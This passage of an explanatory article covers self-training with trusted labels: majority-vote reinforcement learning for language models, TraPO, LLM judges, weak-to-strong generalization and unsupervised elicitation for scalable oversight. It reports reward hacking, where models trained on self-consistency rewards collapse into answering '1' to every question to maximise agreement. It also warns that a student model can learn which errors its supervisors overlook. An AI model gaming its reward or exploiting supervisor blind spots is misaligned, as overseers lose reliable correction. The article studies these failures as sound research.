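| 0 | 0.1% | 20.1% | 20.3% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 10.2% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| 6 | 5.8% | 0.5% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 12.3% | 0.2% | 12.4% |

The total error falls until the fourth round and then rises. By the tenth round, about half of the gain over the first fit is gone, and the model is worse than it was after one round. Eventually it would lose everything it had learned. Self-training helps less when the seed labels are cleaner. If the noise variance is only 1% of the signal's, the first round barely lowers the error and the second raises it.

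The benefit depends on how distinct the signal is from the noise. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the loop removes signal and noise at the same rate, and there is no U-shape. If there are fewer features than examples, the student reproduces its teacher exactly, so self-training does nothing. When the signal is strong enough, the loop can beat a well-tuned ridge regression on the seeds, because ridge shrinks the signal along with the noise.

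Forgetting is a self-bias towards zero, so human labels would limit it. If people also labelled each round's inputs and their labels had a weight of 0.1, the signal in this example would settle at about 71% of its true strength instead of vanishing. At a weight of 0.5, it would settle at 93%, close to the first fit's 96%. But the new labels would also add new noise.

Stopping after the right number of rounds is cheaper than collecting more labels, if one can tell when to stop. Wu and colleagues propose a form of cross-validation that estimates the error after every round, and prove that it works in their linear setting. For a neural network, the usual method is to test each round's model on human labels it wasn't trained on.

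*Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* trained a speech-generating model on seeds and self-labels together. The labels mark which words a speaker emphasised or which of five emotions a recording expresses. To label a recording, the researchers froze the model and searched for the label that let it reproduce the recording best. In the smaller seed sets, people had labelled 1% of the data or less, so pooling gave a seed share of at most about 0.01.

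For emotions, nearly all the improvement came in the first round. With 5% of the recordings labelled, the self-labels' F1 score rose from about 0.35 to over 0.45 and then changed little. Emphasis took more rounds to improve, and in both tasks the score eventually levelled off or fell. With only 50 labelled recordings, the emotion labels did not improve at all. With 20% of the data labelled, self-training improved neither task. These results fit the linear model fairly well, since a good first fit leaves little noise to remove, although a model trained on 50 examples may be too poor to start from.

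Training for fifty passes through the data per round, which had spoiled the emphasis labels in one setting, also lowered the accuracy of the emotion labels below the first model's for every seed set. The results above used ten passes with the same mixture of seeds and self-labels, so the seed share can't explain the difference. More likely, longer training let the model memorise more of its wrong labels, which means a larger δ in every round.

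The researchers then trained a new model from scratch on the labels from the best round, as measured on held-out human labels. Listeners compared its speech with that of a model trained on the first round's labels. They preferred the model trained on the later labels in both emphasis tests, by about two to one, and in one of the two emotion tests. The other emotion test was a tie.

### What recursion does to confidence

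A loop can also change a model's confidence without changing its accuracy, as in the trivia experiment by Sumit and colleagues. They distinguish the overall level of confidence from the ranking, meaning whether the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. You can adjust the overall level by dividing all the model's raw scores by a single number, the *temperature*, before they become probabilities.

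The starting model was right on 57% of the test questions but had an average confidence of 96%, so any change that lowered its confidence would have looked like an improvement. The researchers therefore first chose a temperature that brought its confidence into line with its accuracy, then measured how far it moved from there over five rounds. The last column of the table gives average precision, a ranking measure that depends most on the answers given with the highest confidence. It was 0.782 at the start.

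| Change to the loop | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | +4.9 points | 0.741 |
| One pass over each answer instead of two | 56.9% | −1.7 points | 0.781 |
| No training on tokens already predicted with over 90% confidence | 56.8% | −1.9 points | 0.767 |
| Focal loss (less weight on confidently predicted tokens) | 56.5% | −13.2 points | 0.811 |
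| Reference answers for half of the questions | 56.9% | −19.0 points | 0.784 |

The last row comes closest to weighting trusted labels, since correct reference answers from the data set replaced half of the model's own. They kept the ranking about as good as it was at the start, but they did not raise accuracy, and they left the model badly underconfident. In a single run with reference answers for a quarter of the questions, the gap was still −13.9 points. A likely reason is that reference answers often contain words to which the model had assigned low probability, and training on them lowers the probability of the words it had rated more likely.

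With a fixed confidence threshold like FixMatch's, more self-labels pass as the model grows overconfident, so the seed share falls. If the mix included many reference answers, fewer self-labels would pass, and the seed share would rise without anyone intending it.

Resetting the temperature after each round largely fixes this. Sumit and colleagues chose the temperature that made the model's average uncertainty on unlabelled questions match that of the calibrated starting model, so they needed no new labels. For the loop with half reference answers, this cut the calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.192 to 0.074. For all but one of the methods they tried, it worked about as well as refitting the temperature on labelled questions.

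But a new temperature changes the ranking very little, so it cannot remove the wrong answers that standard self-training had moved to the top. Filtering by confidence may add more of them. When the loop trained the model only on the half of its answers with the highest confidence, the model ended 4.6 points overconfident, while training on a random half left it 0.3 points underconfident. The filtered loop ran only once, but overconfidence is the expected result, because the filter trains the model on its own most confident answers.

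## Language models trained on their own answers with a labelled minority

In the trivia experiment, training on the most confident answers made the model more overconfident. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect when it rewards a language model for answers that match its other answers to the same question. In that setting, known answers to a minority of the questions can serve as the seed labels.

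### Rewards with and without an answer key

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each question, and the program gives a reward of 1 to every solution whose final answer matches the reference answer and 0 to the rest. A solution's *advantage* A_i is its reward minus the average reward for that question, which some versions also divide by the standard deviation. Training then moves the parameters in the direction

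Σ_i A_i ∇ log π(y_i | x),

where π(y_i | x) is the probability that the model gives to solution y_i of question x. Solutions with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops the reference answers and rewards the solutions that reach the most common final answer. This majority answer is a self-label. The current model produces a new self-label each time a question comes up, so a round can be as short as one training step.

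A car drives 60 km at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h. Suppose six of ten solutions give its average speed as 45 km/h, three give the correct 40 km/h and one gives 50 km/h. The table shows each solution's advantage divided by the standard deviation.

| Final answer | Solutions | Rewarded by majority vote | Rewarded by true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 km/h (wrong) | 6 | +0.82 | −0.65 |
| 40 km/h (right) | 3 | −1.22 | +1.53 |
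| 50 km/h (wrong) | 1 | −1.22 | −0.65 |

With majority voting, the update makes the careless average more likely and each correct solution less likely. If the model had one adjustable score per answer and trained on this question alone, three gradient steps of size 1 on the average reward would raise the share of "45" from 60% to 81% and cut the share of "40" from 30% to 13%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training drives the probability of the initially most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is right. Once all ten solutions agree, every advantage is zero and the question no longer changes the model, so only training on other questions can correct the answer.

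*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong majority vote. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may favour a less probable one. Drawing more samples reduces only the second error. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the wrong answer wins the vote 17% of the time with ten samples and about 4% of the time with 64.

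### Large gains on mathematics

Zuo and colleagues trained models on each test's questions, without the answers, and then measured accuracy on the same test. AIME, AMC and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2% | 35.6 → 68.1% | 46.7 → 83.4% | 29.1 → 27.7% |
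| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0% | 32.6 → 59.3% | 55.8 → 83.2% | 33.2 → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0% | 23.3 → 32.3% | 48.6 → 63.7% | 30.8 → 34.1% |

On MATH-500, the 7B model did almost as well as when it trained on the same questions with their true answers. Gains were smaller on harder questions. A 1.5B model improved by 45 points on the easiest of the test's five difficulty levels and by 17 on the hardest. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so some of the improvement may have little to do with the votes.

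At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to how widely the wrong answers varied. The most common answer made up 16.6% of all answers, so most wrong solutions didn't match it and correctly received a reward of 0.

This explanation is incomplete. Suppose that two of ten solutions share a wrong answer, seven each have a different wrong answer, and one is right. Seven of the ten rewards are correct, but the update still favours a wrong answer because the two matching solutions have an advantage of +2 and the right one has −0.5.

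### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Wilson and colleagues explain the gains by the combined effect of all the questions in a batch. The questions share the same parameters, so training on one changes the answers to the others. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, and on 82% of them the update from majority votes still made correct answers more likely.

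What matters, then, is whether the errors from different questions add up. Let ε be the share of questions with a wrong majority answer and B the number of questions in a batch. Let ρ_g measure how far the true gradients of different questions point the same way, and let ρ_e measure the same for the errors. If errors and true gradients are equally large, the size R of the misdirected part of the update, relative to the true update, is given by

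R² = ε × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g).

With a fifth of the votes wrong and ρ_g = 0.02, R is:

| Questions per batch | Unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Errors as aligned as the true gradients (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 18% | 26% |
| 2,560 | 6% | 21% |

As with the random and systematic errors discussed earlier, unrelated gradient errors cancel as the batch grows, while aligned errors never fall below 20%. In Qwen3-4B-Base, ρ_g was about 0.02 on questions with a correct majority, and the true gradients were roughly 30 to 60 times more aligned than the voting errors.

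A test with deliberately wrong rewards confirmed that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. When Wilson and colleagues flipped 20% of the correct rewards at random, the expected update still pointed in the true direction (cosine of 1, within error). When they flipped the same share by a rule based on solution length, the cosine fell to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31%, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the true direction. A model that carelessly averages rates on many different problems would make systematic errors like these.

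Training on true answers eventually gave higher accuracy than training on votes, even though the voting errors were largely unrelated from one step to the next. After 20 training steps, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answers on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true answers. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues tracked, the voting errors accumulated slightly faster than they would in a random walk, which suggests that they were not completely unrelated.

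### Collapse into a single answer

Longer runs can destroy the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on three collections of mathematics problems and tested it on other problems. When trained on MATH or past AIME papers, the model matched the peak accuracy it reached when trained with true answers. When trained on the harder DAPO collection, it improved for about 400 to 600 steps and then deteriorated. By step 1,200, it answered every question with incoherent text followed by the final answer "1".

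Giving that same answer to every problem earns the highest possible reward, because all solutions agree, even though the model is no longer solving the problems. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data also ended in collapse.

Other experiments show the same fragility. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only one model, which was specialised in mathematics, stayed stable under long training with majority votes. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that the collapse can be confined to the final answer. The models inserted a consistent wrong answer at the end of largely orderly reasoning, and their scores on programming and general knowledge changed little.

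Small data sets are safer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the model soon gave a single answer to each question, after which the advantages were close to zero and learning stopped. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports that small data sets prevent collapse. With a large data set, any general habit that increases agreement keeps receiving reward on new questions.

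Shafayat and colleagues found three remedies:

- They held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 questions with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. This point was close to the best one for the other tests too.
- They took all the majority votes from the starting model and kept them fixed. A model that answers "1" to everything then earns almost nothing.
- They trained on the easiest third of the questions. Choosing these by how strongly the starting model's solutions agreed, which needs no true answers, also prevented collapse for three passes through the data.

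Wilson and colleagues found less support for fixed votes. In their experiments, votes from the starting model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current one but delivered much less of the true update. The two results are compatible because Wilson and colleagues studied the first 20 steps, while Shafayat and colleagues studied hundreds. Fresh votes may teach the model more per step but also let the training target worsen along with the model until it collapses.

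Some newer methods check the answer that wins a vote before rewarding it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to catch popular wrong answers, whose share of the vote otherwise grows over the training rounds. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers.

### How much weight prevents collapse

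Labelled questions make the constant answer less profitable. Suppose that they carry a share w of the total reward, and that "1" is the true answer to 2% of them. A model that always answers "1" then earns an average reward of 0.02w + (1 − w). A model that works out each question earns wa + (1 − w)s, where a is its accuracy and s is the average share of its solutions that match the majority. Working out the questions pays better if

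w > (1 − s) / ((1 − s) + (a − 0.02)).

The last column gives the matching per-label weight for 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled questions.

| Questions | Accuracy a | Agreement s | Seed share needed | Per-label weight r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 90% | 11% | 0.4 |
| Medium | 50% | 70% | 38% | 1.9 |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 77% | 10 |

This agrees with the finding that easy questions delay collapse. It also means that labelling a quarter of the questions, and counting each labelled question once, would be enough for easy collections but not for hard ones. However, the calculation compares only the end results, and training may never reach the constant answer even where that answer scores higher. A large network could also memorise the labelled questions and answer "1" to all the others, and no weight on the labelled questions would prevent this.

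### TraPO: choosing unlabelled questions by their history

*TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains models on questions of which a minority are labelled. Its *hybrid reward* goes to solutions that match the true answer for labelled questions and the majority answer for unlabelled ones.

Training begins with a warm-up, usually eight passes through the data, in which only the labelled questions change the model. During each of these passes, the method records a *pass rate* for every question. This is the share of the question's eight solutions that match the true answer, or the majority answer if the question is unlabelled.

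After the warm-up, the method averages the histories of the labelled questions and measures the cosine similarity between this average and each unlabelled question's history. It trains on the most similar tenth of the unlabelled questions and on any others above a similarity threshold. It then adds their histories to the average.

For example, the labelled questions' average pass rate might rise from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6. An unlabelled question whose pass rate rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.8 has a similarity of 0.999, and one whose pass rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2 has a similarity of 0.64. But if the model answers a question with the same careless average 90% of the time in every pass, the similarity is still 0.93. The method therefore detects agreement that grows along with accuracy on the labelled questions, which suggests but doesn't prove that the majority answer is correct.

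The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged accuracy over six mathematics tests.

| Training questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabelled, best method | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labelled + 3,000 unlabelled, majority votes | 39.2% |
| 1,000 labelled + 3,000 unlabelled, best confidence reward | 40.0% |
| 1,000 labelled + 3,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 42.6% |
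| 4,000 labelled | 43.1% |
| 4,000 labelled + 12,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 labelled | 45.5% |

Adding all 3,000 unlabelled questions gained at most 0.6 points, and lost 0.2 with majority votes. Adding them with selection gained 3.2 points, nearly as much as labelling them all.

The last two rows are effectively a tie, since repeated runs of TraPO in the smaller setting varied by about 0.4 points. TraPO therefore needed only 4,000 labels to match training on 45,000. Full labelling did better on AIME 2024 (25.1% against 24.3%) and AMC (62.0% against 60.0%), although the abstract reports that TraPO won on every benchmark. On three tests outside mathematics, TraPO scored 59.7% against 57.3% for full labelling.

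### Selection compared with weight

Selection also changes the seed share. If every question counts equally, w is 0.25 with all 3,000 unlabelled questions and 0.53 with 30% of them. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing that 30%:

| Unlabelled questions used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 39.2% |
| 30%, chosen at random | 39.7% |
| 30%, chosen by confidence | 40.2–40.5% |
| 30%, chosen by TraPO | 41.8% |

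Choosing self-labels at random, with the same seed share as TraPO, gained only 0.5 points over using all of them. Choosing them by history, as TraPO does, added another 2.1 points. In this experiment, the choice of self-labels mattered more than their ratio to the seeds.

Weight may still matter, because the warm-up is itself a weighting scheme, with a seed share of 1 at first and a lower one later, like Lee's schedule for image classifiers. Average accuracy rose from 39.2% after a warm-up of two passes to 42.6% after five and 43.1% after eight, then fell to 42.1% after twelve. Longer warm-ups also produce longer histories to select from, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. A higher per-label weight with all 3,000 unlabelled questions included might have recovered part of the gain, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

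The labelled questions also helped when the unlabelled ones came from other subjects. With 1,000 labelled mathematics questions and 1,000 unlabelled questions from outside mathematics, TraPO reached 56.9% on the three non-mathematics tests. Using plain majority votes as labels for the unlabelled questions gave 45.8%, and labelling all 2,000 gave 57.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gain over plain majority votes was only about one point on both groups of tests. Yang and colleagues recommend the method mainly where training on the labelled questions already works well.

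TraPO's theoretical guarantee adds little to these results. The proof treats the majority's share of the votes as an estimate of the probability that the model gives the true answer. In the ten-solution example, the share is 0.6 and the probability is 0.3, and drawing more solutions would not make them equal. The support for TraPO is therefore experimental, and it comes from models of up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where a program can compare two answers exactly.

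### Model judges and chains of reasoning

A stronger model can also supply the reward for unlabelled questions. In Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, a small student model writes a solution and a larger judge model answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it is correct. The reward is

1 / (1 + e^(−u)), with u = (log p(Yes) − log p(No)) / τ,

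where τ controls how sharply the reward responds to the judge's confidence. Rewards below a set threshold become zero. If the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the reward is 0.8 with τ = 1 and 0.67 with τ = 2. The judge needs only one prediction step per solution, which makes the method cheap enough to use throughout training.

The total loss is a weighted average of the loss on labelled questions, which uses true answers, and the loss on unlabelled questions, which uses the judge or a separately trained scoring model. The user sets the seed share directly, as the weight on the labelled loss. For school mathematics, the data included 7,356 labelled questions from GSM8K and about 385,500 unlabelled ones, so pooling them would have given a seed share of about 0.02.

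Training on both true answers and a judge model's rewards improved mathematical reasoning scores more than training on true answers alone, by 5 to 10 points for students with fewer than a billion parameters and by about 1.5 points for a 6.7B student. Shen and colleagues report that the true answers stabilised the judge's rewards and that the judge improved results on related tasks. Because the judge is a separate model, it is less likely to make the same mistakes as the student.

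The semi-supervised chain-of-thought method of He and colleagues keeps whole solutions as self-labels when the model's repeated answers agree. On three arithmetic collections other than GSM8K, 96% to 100% of the answers it kept were right. Using the kept solutions as worked examples in prompts improved accuracy by one point on GSM8K and two on SVAMP, but made results slightly worse on AQuA, perhaps because a correct solution to one question can be a poor example for another.

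They also propose, but don't test, a training loss that gives each kept solution a weight of 1 − H, where H is the measure of disagreement. The ten solutions with a 6–3–1 split have an H of 0.39, so if the majority answer passed the threshold, each solution giving the careless average would get a weight of 0.61. If all ten solutions had made the same mistake, each would get a weight of 1. Agreement between answers also doesn't reveal when a correct final answer follows from faulty reasoning.

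### When no program can check the answer

Majority voting needs answers that match exactly, so it can't compare two essays or two explanations. Training on such tasks usually relies on *preference data*, in which a person or a model chooses the better of two responses. A reward model R turns these choices into scores, usually by assuming that response a beats response b with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(R(a) − R(b)))).

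In semi-supervised reward modelling, the reward model R first learns from human comparisons, then labels new pairs of responses and trains on both sets. This can reinforce R's errors, as it can in classification. Suppose R scores a fluent explanation that carelessly miscalculates an average one point higher than a correct but clumsy one. R then assigns a 73% probability to the fluent explanation being better, and training on that choice as a hard label widens the gap between their scores.

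In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024), one model both writes and judges the responses. According to Shen and colleagues, the model generates its own preference data in each round and trains on it with direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

How much human preferences restrain such a loop depends on which rounds use them. If only the first model is trained on them, the seed share is zero in every later round, and nothing limits how much self-bias accumulates. Reusing the same human comparisons in every round keeps the seed share positive, but those comparisons are between responses that earlier models wrote.

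Suppose there are 1,000 human comparisons and 9,000 self-labelled ones, and the model's responses become more polished over the rounds. If 30% of the human comparisons and 90% of the self-labelled ones concern polished responses, human labels make up 10% of the data overall but only 3.6% of the comparisons of polished responses. New human comparisons of the current model's responses would add human labels where the model now makes its mistakes.

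A measurement by Wilson and colleagues suggests that human labels matter more when a reward model scores the answers than when majority voting does. On mathematics questions, where answers could be checked, they compared the expected update from an off-the-shelf reward model with the true update. The cosine between the two was 0.982, an angle of about 11 degrees. For majority votes on the same solutions, it was 0.997, which is within error of 1. The reward model's deviation is small, but larger batches would not remove it, because the model favoured certain kinds of response on every question and so its errors shared a direction.

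## Whether trusted labels keep scalable oversight on target

Human labels can correct a reward model only on responses that people can judge. *Scalable oversight* covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided, such as checking a million lines of code. Self-training could help by extending the standard people set on easy cases to hard ones, but the trusted labels would then be most plentiful and most accurate on the easy cases, where self-training is needed least.

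Correct labels on easy cases don't always help with hard ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained models from the GPT-4 family on easy chess puzzles with the right answers. The training improved the models' performance on somewhat harder puzzles but not on the hardest, where they sometimes did slightly worse than before. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes an unresolved disagreement among earlier studies. One found easy training data almost as good as hard data for hard tests, while others found that hard data generalised better.

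### Two ways to miss the target

Suppose the examiners start marking long proofs, and they disagree with the model about two groups of faulty ones. Proofs in the first group have a gap that is hard to spot in a long calculation. The examiners pass 60% of these, and the model passes 10%. Proofs in the second group break the exam's rule that students must name every theorem they use. The examiners pass 5% of these by oversight, and the model passes 80% because published mathematics often leaves the names out.

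If the student learns the weighted average of the two sources, it passes these shares:

| Seed share w | Proofs with a hidden gap | Proofs that break the naming rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 72.5% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 42.5% |
| 0.9 | 55% | 12.5% |

Both columns should be zero. A high seed share makes the student copy the examiners' mistakes, and a low one makes it apply the model's general idea of a good proof instead of this exam's standard. No single weight avoids both problems, because in both cases the training data show the same thing, a model disagreeing with an examiner's mark.

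The log-odds rule for overturning a seed also fails to separate labels about gaps in a calculation from labels about the naming rule. It needs the examiners' error rate, and examiners can be wrong about whether a calculation has a gap. They can also misapply the naming rule, but they can't be mistaken about what it is because they set it, so no number of model votes should overturn it.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

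Burns and colleagues studied how far a model can avoid copying its supervisor's mistakes. A small model stands in for the human supervisor, and a larger one for an AI system that exceeds human ability. They trained the small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the best result it could reach. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

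PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If a supervisor has 60% accuracy, its student has 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would have a PGR of zero. *Weak-to-strong generalization* means a PGR above zero. The hope is that a large pretrained model already represents the concept of a sound proof, so the supervisor's labels only have to indicate which of the model's concepts people want it to use.

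On 22 language tasks, students nearly always beat their supervisors. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR was about 25%. An *auxiliary confidence loss* raised it to nearly 80%. This loss replaces each training target with a mixture,

(1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's hardened prediction,

where hardening turns the student's probability into 0 or 1. The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The cut-off for hardening moves so that half of each batch counts as positive, which suits tasks with equally common classes.

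For example, a supervisor may be certain that a proof is sound while the student gives "sound" a probability of 0.3. The student's hardened prediction is 0, so with α = 0.75 the target is 0.25. Training therefore makes the student slightly more confident that the proof is faulty, even though the supervisor labeled it sound. This target is the hard version of Reed and colleagues' mixture, with a weight of 0.25 on the label instead of 0.8.

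The confidence loss thus gives the supervisor's labels little influence once training is under way. That helps if the student is right about a hidden gap, but it would also let the student ignore the naming rule. The language tasks tested only the first situation, since the supervisor was wrong whenever its labels differed from the correct ones.

The method helped little or did harm when the student was only slightly stronger than its supervisor. On the human preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, ordinary training on weak labels usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues found no method that worked in every setting.

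The results also depended on how easily the student could learn the supervisor's errors. In one test, the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce its mistakes and barely improved on the supervisor. When the labels were equally accurate but their errors were random, the student did much better than its labels. In another test, every question included the supervisor's verdict, which made copying trivial. PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss.

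This suggests a risk for human labels, because Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people would say. A student model that can predict which gaps examiners overlook can learn to overlook them too.

More recent methods have recovered much more of the gap in some settings. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent a week tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% in five days. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and the scores came from correct labels, so trusted labels guided the search even though the students never trained on them.

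One of two ideas that the agents found also worked on mathematics and code, while the other failed on code, where the student's initial predictions were weaker. The researchers also tried one of the best ideas on production data for Claude Sonnet 4.0. The method estimates how the supervisor's error rate varies between examples and uses Bayes' theorem to combine this estimate with the student's own judgement. Accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, within the noise, because the model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels.

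### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In the original experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had trained on. People who label easy cases and then supervise hard ones are in a worse position. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, had a supervisor label images from unfamiliar sources. They tested 19 ways of degrading ordinary photographs, such as blurring, and the student did worse than its supervisor on 11.

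They also used photographs from new wildlife cameras, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from different years. The last row shows a test without any such change.

| Images | Supervisor | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 43.8% | 46.8% | 48.0% | 94.8% |
| Tissue | 66.9% | 67.8% | 68.9% | 97.9% |
| Satellite | 26.2% | 25.7% | 24.8% | 59.7% |
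| ImageNet, no change | 54.9% | 66.8% | 68.3% | 74.5% |

The confidence loss recovered 68% of the gap on ImageNet but an average of 2.8% on the three unfamiliar collections. Results on text varied more. On product reviews by new reviewers, the loss recovered 0.5%, 18% and 48% of the gap for three pairs of models.

Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors. The student first learns from the examples on which they all agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor as training continues. With three supervisors, RAVEN recovered 16% of the gap on the image collections, compared with 10% for a plain average. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, although it had no correct labels to judge them by. But the examples used in the first stage will include any mistakes that all the supervisors make.

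Preference data show a similar weakness. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on weak labels from one data set and tested them on others meant to capture the same quality, such as harmlessness. One student trained with the confidence loss had a PGR of 1,537% on its own data set but did slightly worse than its supervisor on another. (A PGR this large means that the supervisor was already very close to the ceiling. A gain of 1.5 points on a gap of 0.1 points gives 1,500%.)

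Le and colleagues suggest that the student comes to rely on features specific to the first data set. Their method penalises changes to the pretrained model's internal representations during training. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but in one case the student still scored 2.6 points below its supervisor on a new data set. Uzunoğlu and colleagues, whose trust functions filter weak labels, also note that errors in these labels often grow when the data change.

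### Labels without people

If human labels are unreliable on hard tasks, it may be better not to use them at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this with *internal coherence maximization* (ICM). It searches for the set of labels D with the highest score

U(D) = α Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions.

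The first term is high when the pretrained model can predict each label from the others. The second counts pairs of labels that cannot both be right, such as two different answers to one question both labeled "true". Without the second term, giving every example the same label can score well, much as answering "1" to every question did under majority voting.

The search usually starts from eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the most likely label according to the model, repairs contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it sometimes accepts a lower score to avoid getting stuck in a local optimum, and it can revise earlier labels. The model then trains on the resulting labels.

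| Task | Comparison labels | Accuracy with comparison labels | Accuracy with ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | Correct | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | Correct | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | One person's choice | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Guessing which blogger is male | Correct | 80.5% | 79.7% |

On the last task, five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so their labels would have been a poor guide. In the third row, human judgement was still the test standard, in the form of the majority choice of four people. ICM predicted that majority choice better than training on single judgements did.

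Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model, which they then used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A separate reward model gave this assistant about the same average score as an assistant trained with production-quality human labels. Their assistant was better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

These results are strong evidence against giving human labels a high weight just because people made them. But ICM can find only concepts that are already salient to the pretrained model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance. The naming rule in the proof example is the same kind of requirement, since a model couldn't infer from its general knowledge of mathematics that this exam has such a rule.

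The search also depends little on its first labels. Starting with entirely wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately, because later steps corrected them. But the search could also revise the first eight labels if they were human judgements that expressed an unusual requirement.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to combine human labels with model-generated ones. A large model can fit a small set of labels in many ways, and favoring answers that are coherent under the pretrained model helps choose among them. The paper describes the coherence step as unsupervised but the full training process as semi-supervised.

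### Coherence and intention

Agreement among a model's labels shows that they follow some consistent rule, which may not be the rule people wanted. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using data that contain a competing rule. They used both methods that need no labels and methods that learn from labels on an easy task and then judge a harder one.

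On politicians' statements, most methods' labels followed political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. On mathematics solutions, adding a remark that someone agreed with one of the answers lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points. Canavan and colleagues think that the methods pick up whatever stands out most to the model.

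They also combined an unsupervised loss on the hard task with a supervised loss on the easy one, similar to the weighted loss used in self-training. This helped only partly. The easy task was comparing the sizes of numbers, so its labels contained little information about what makes a political statement accurate. They did not test fine-tuning or the confidence loss. A method related to ICM, which uses less compute, repeatedly prompts the model with its own labels. It followed the prompt better than the other methods on one data set, where the requested feature was sexual explicitness and the competing feature was toxicity.

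Li and Cai give a general reason why agreement between labellers cannot show that their labels are correct. Each labeller j's label is the true value f plus an error e_j. The labels would be exactly the same if the true value were f + h and every error were e_j − h. Comparing labellers can therefore reveal how their errors differ, but not an error they all share.

In Li and Cai's linear setting, the number of clean labels needed to choose among labellers depends on the number of unresolved differences between their students, which is at most one fewer than the number of labellers. It doesn't grow with the size of the student's representation, so a small seed set can be enough. But the result assumes that the clean labels are right on average for every input, and people often can't provide such labels on hard tasks.

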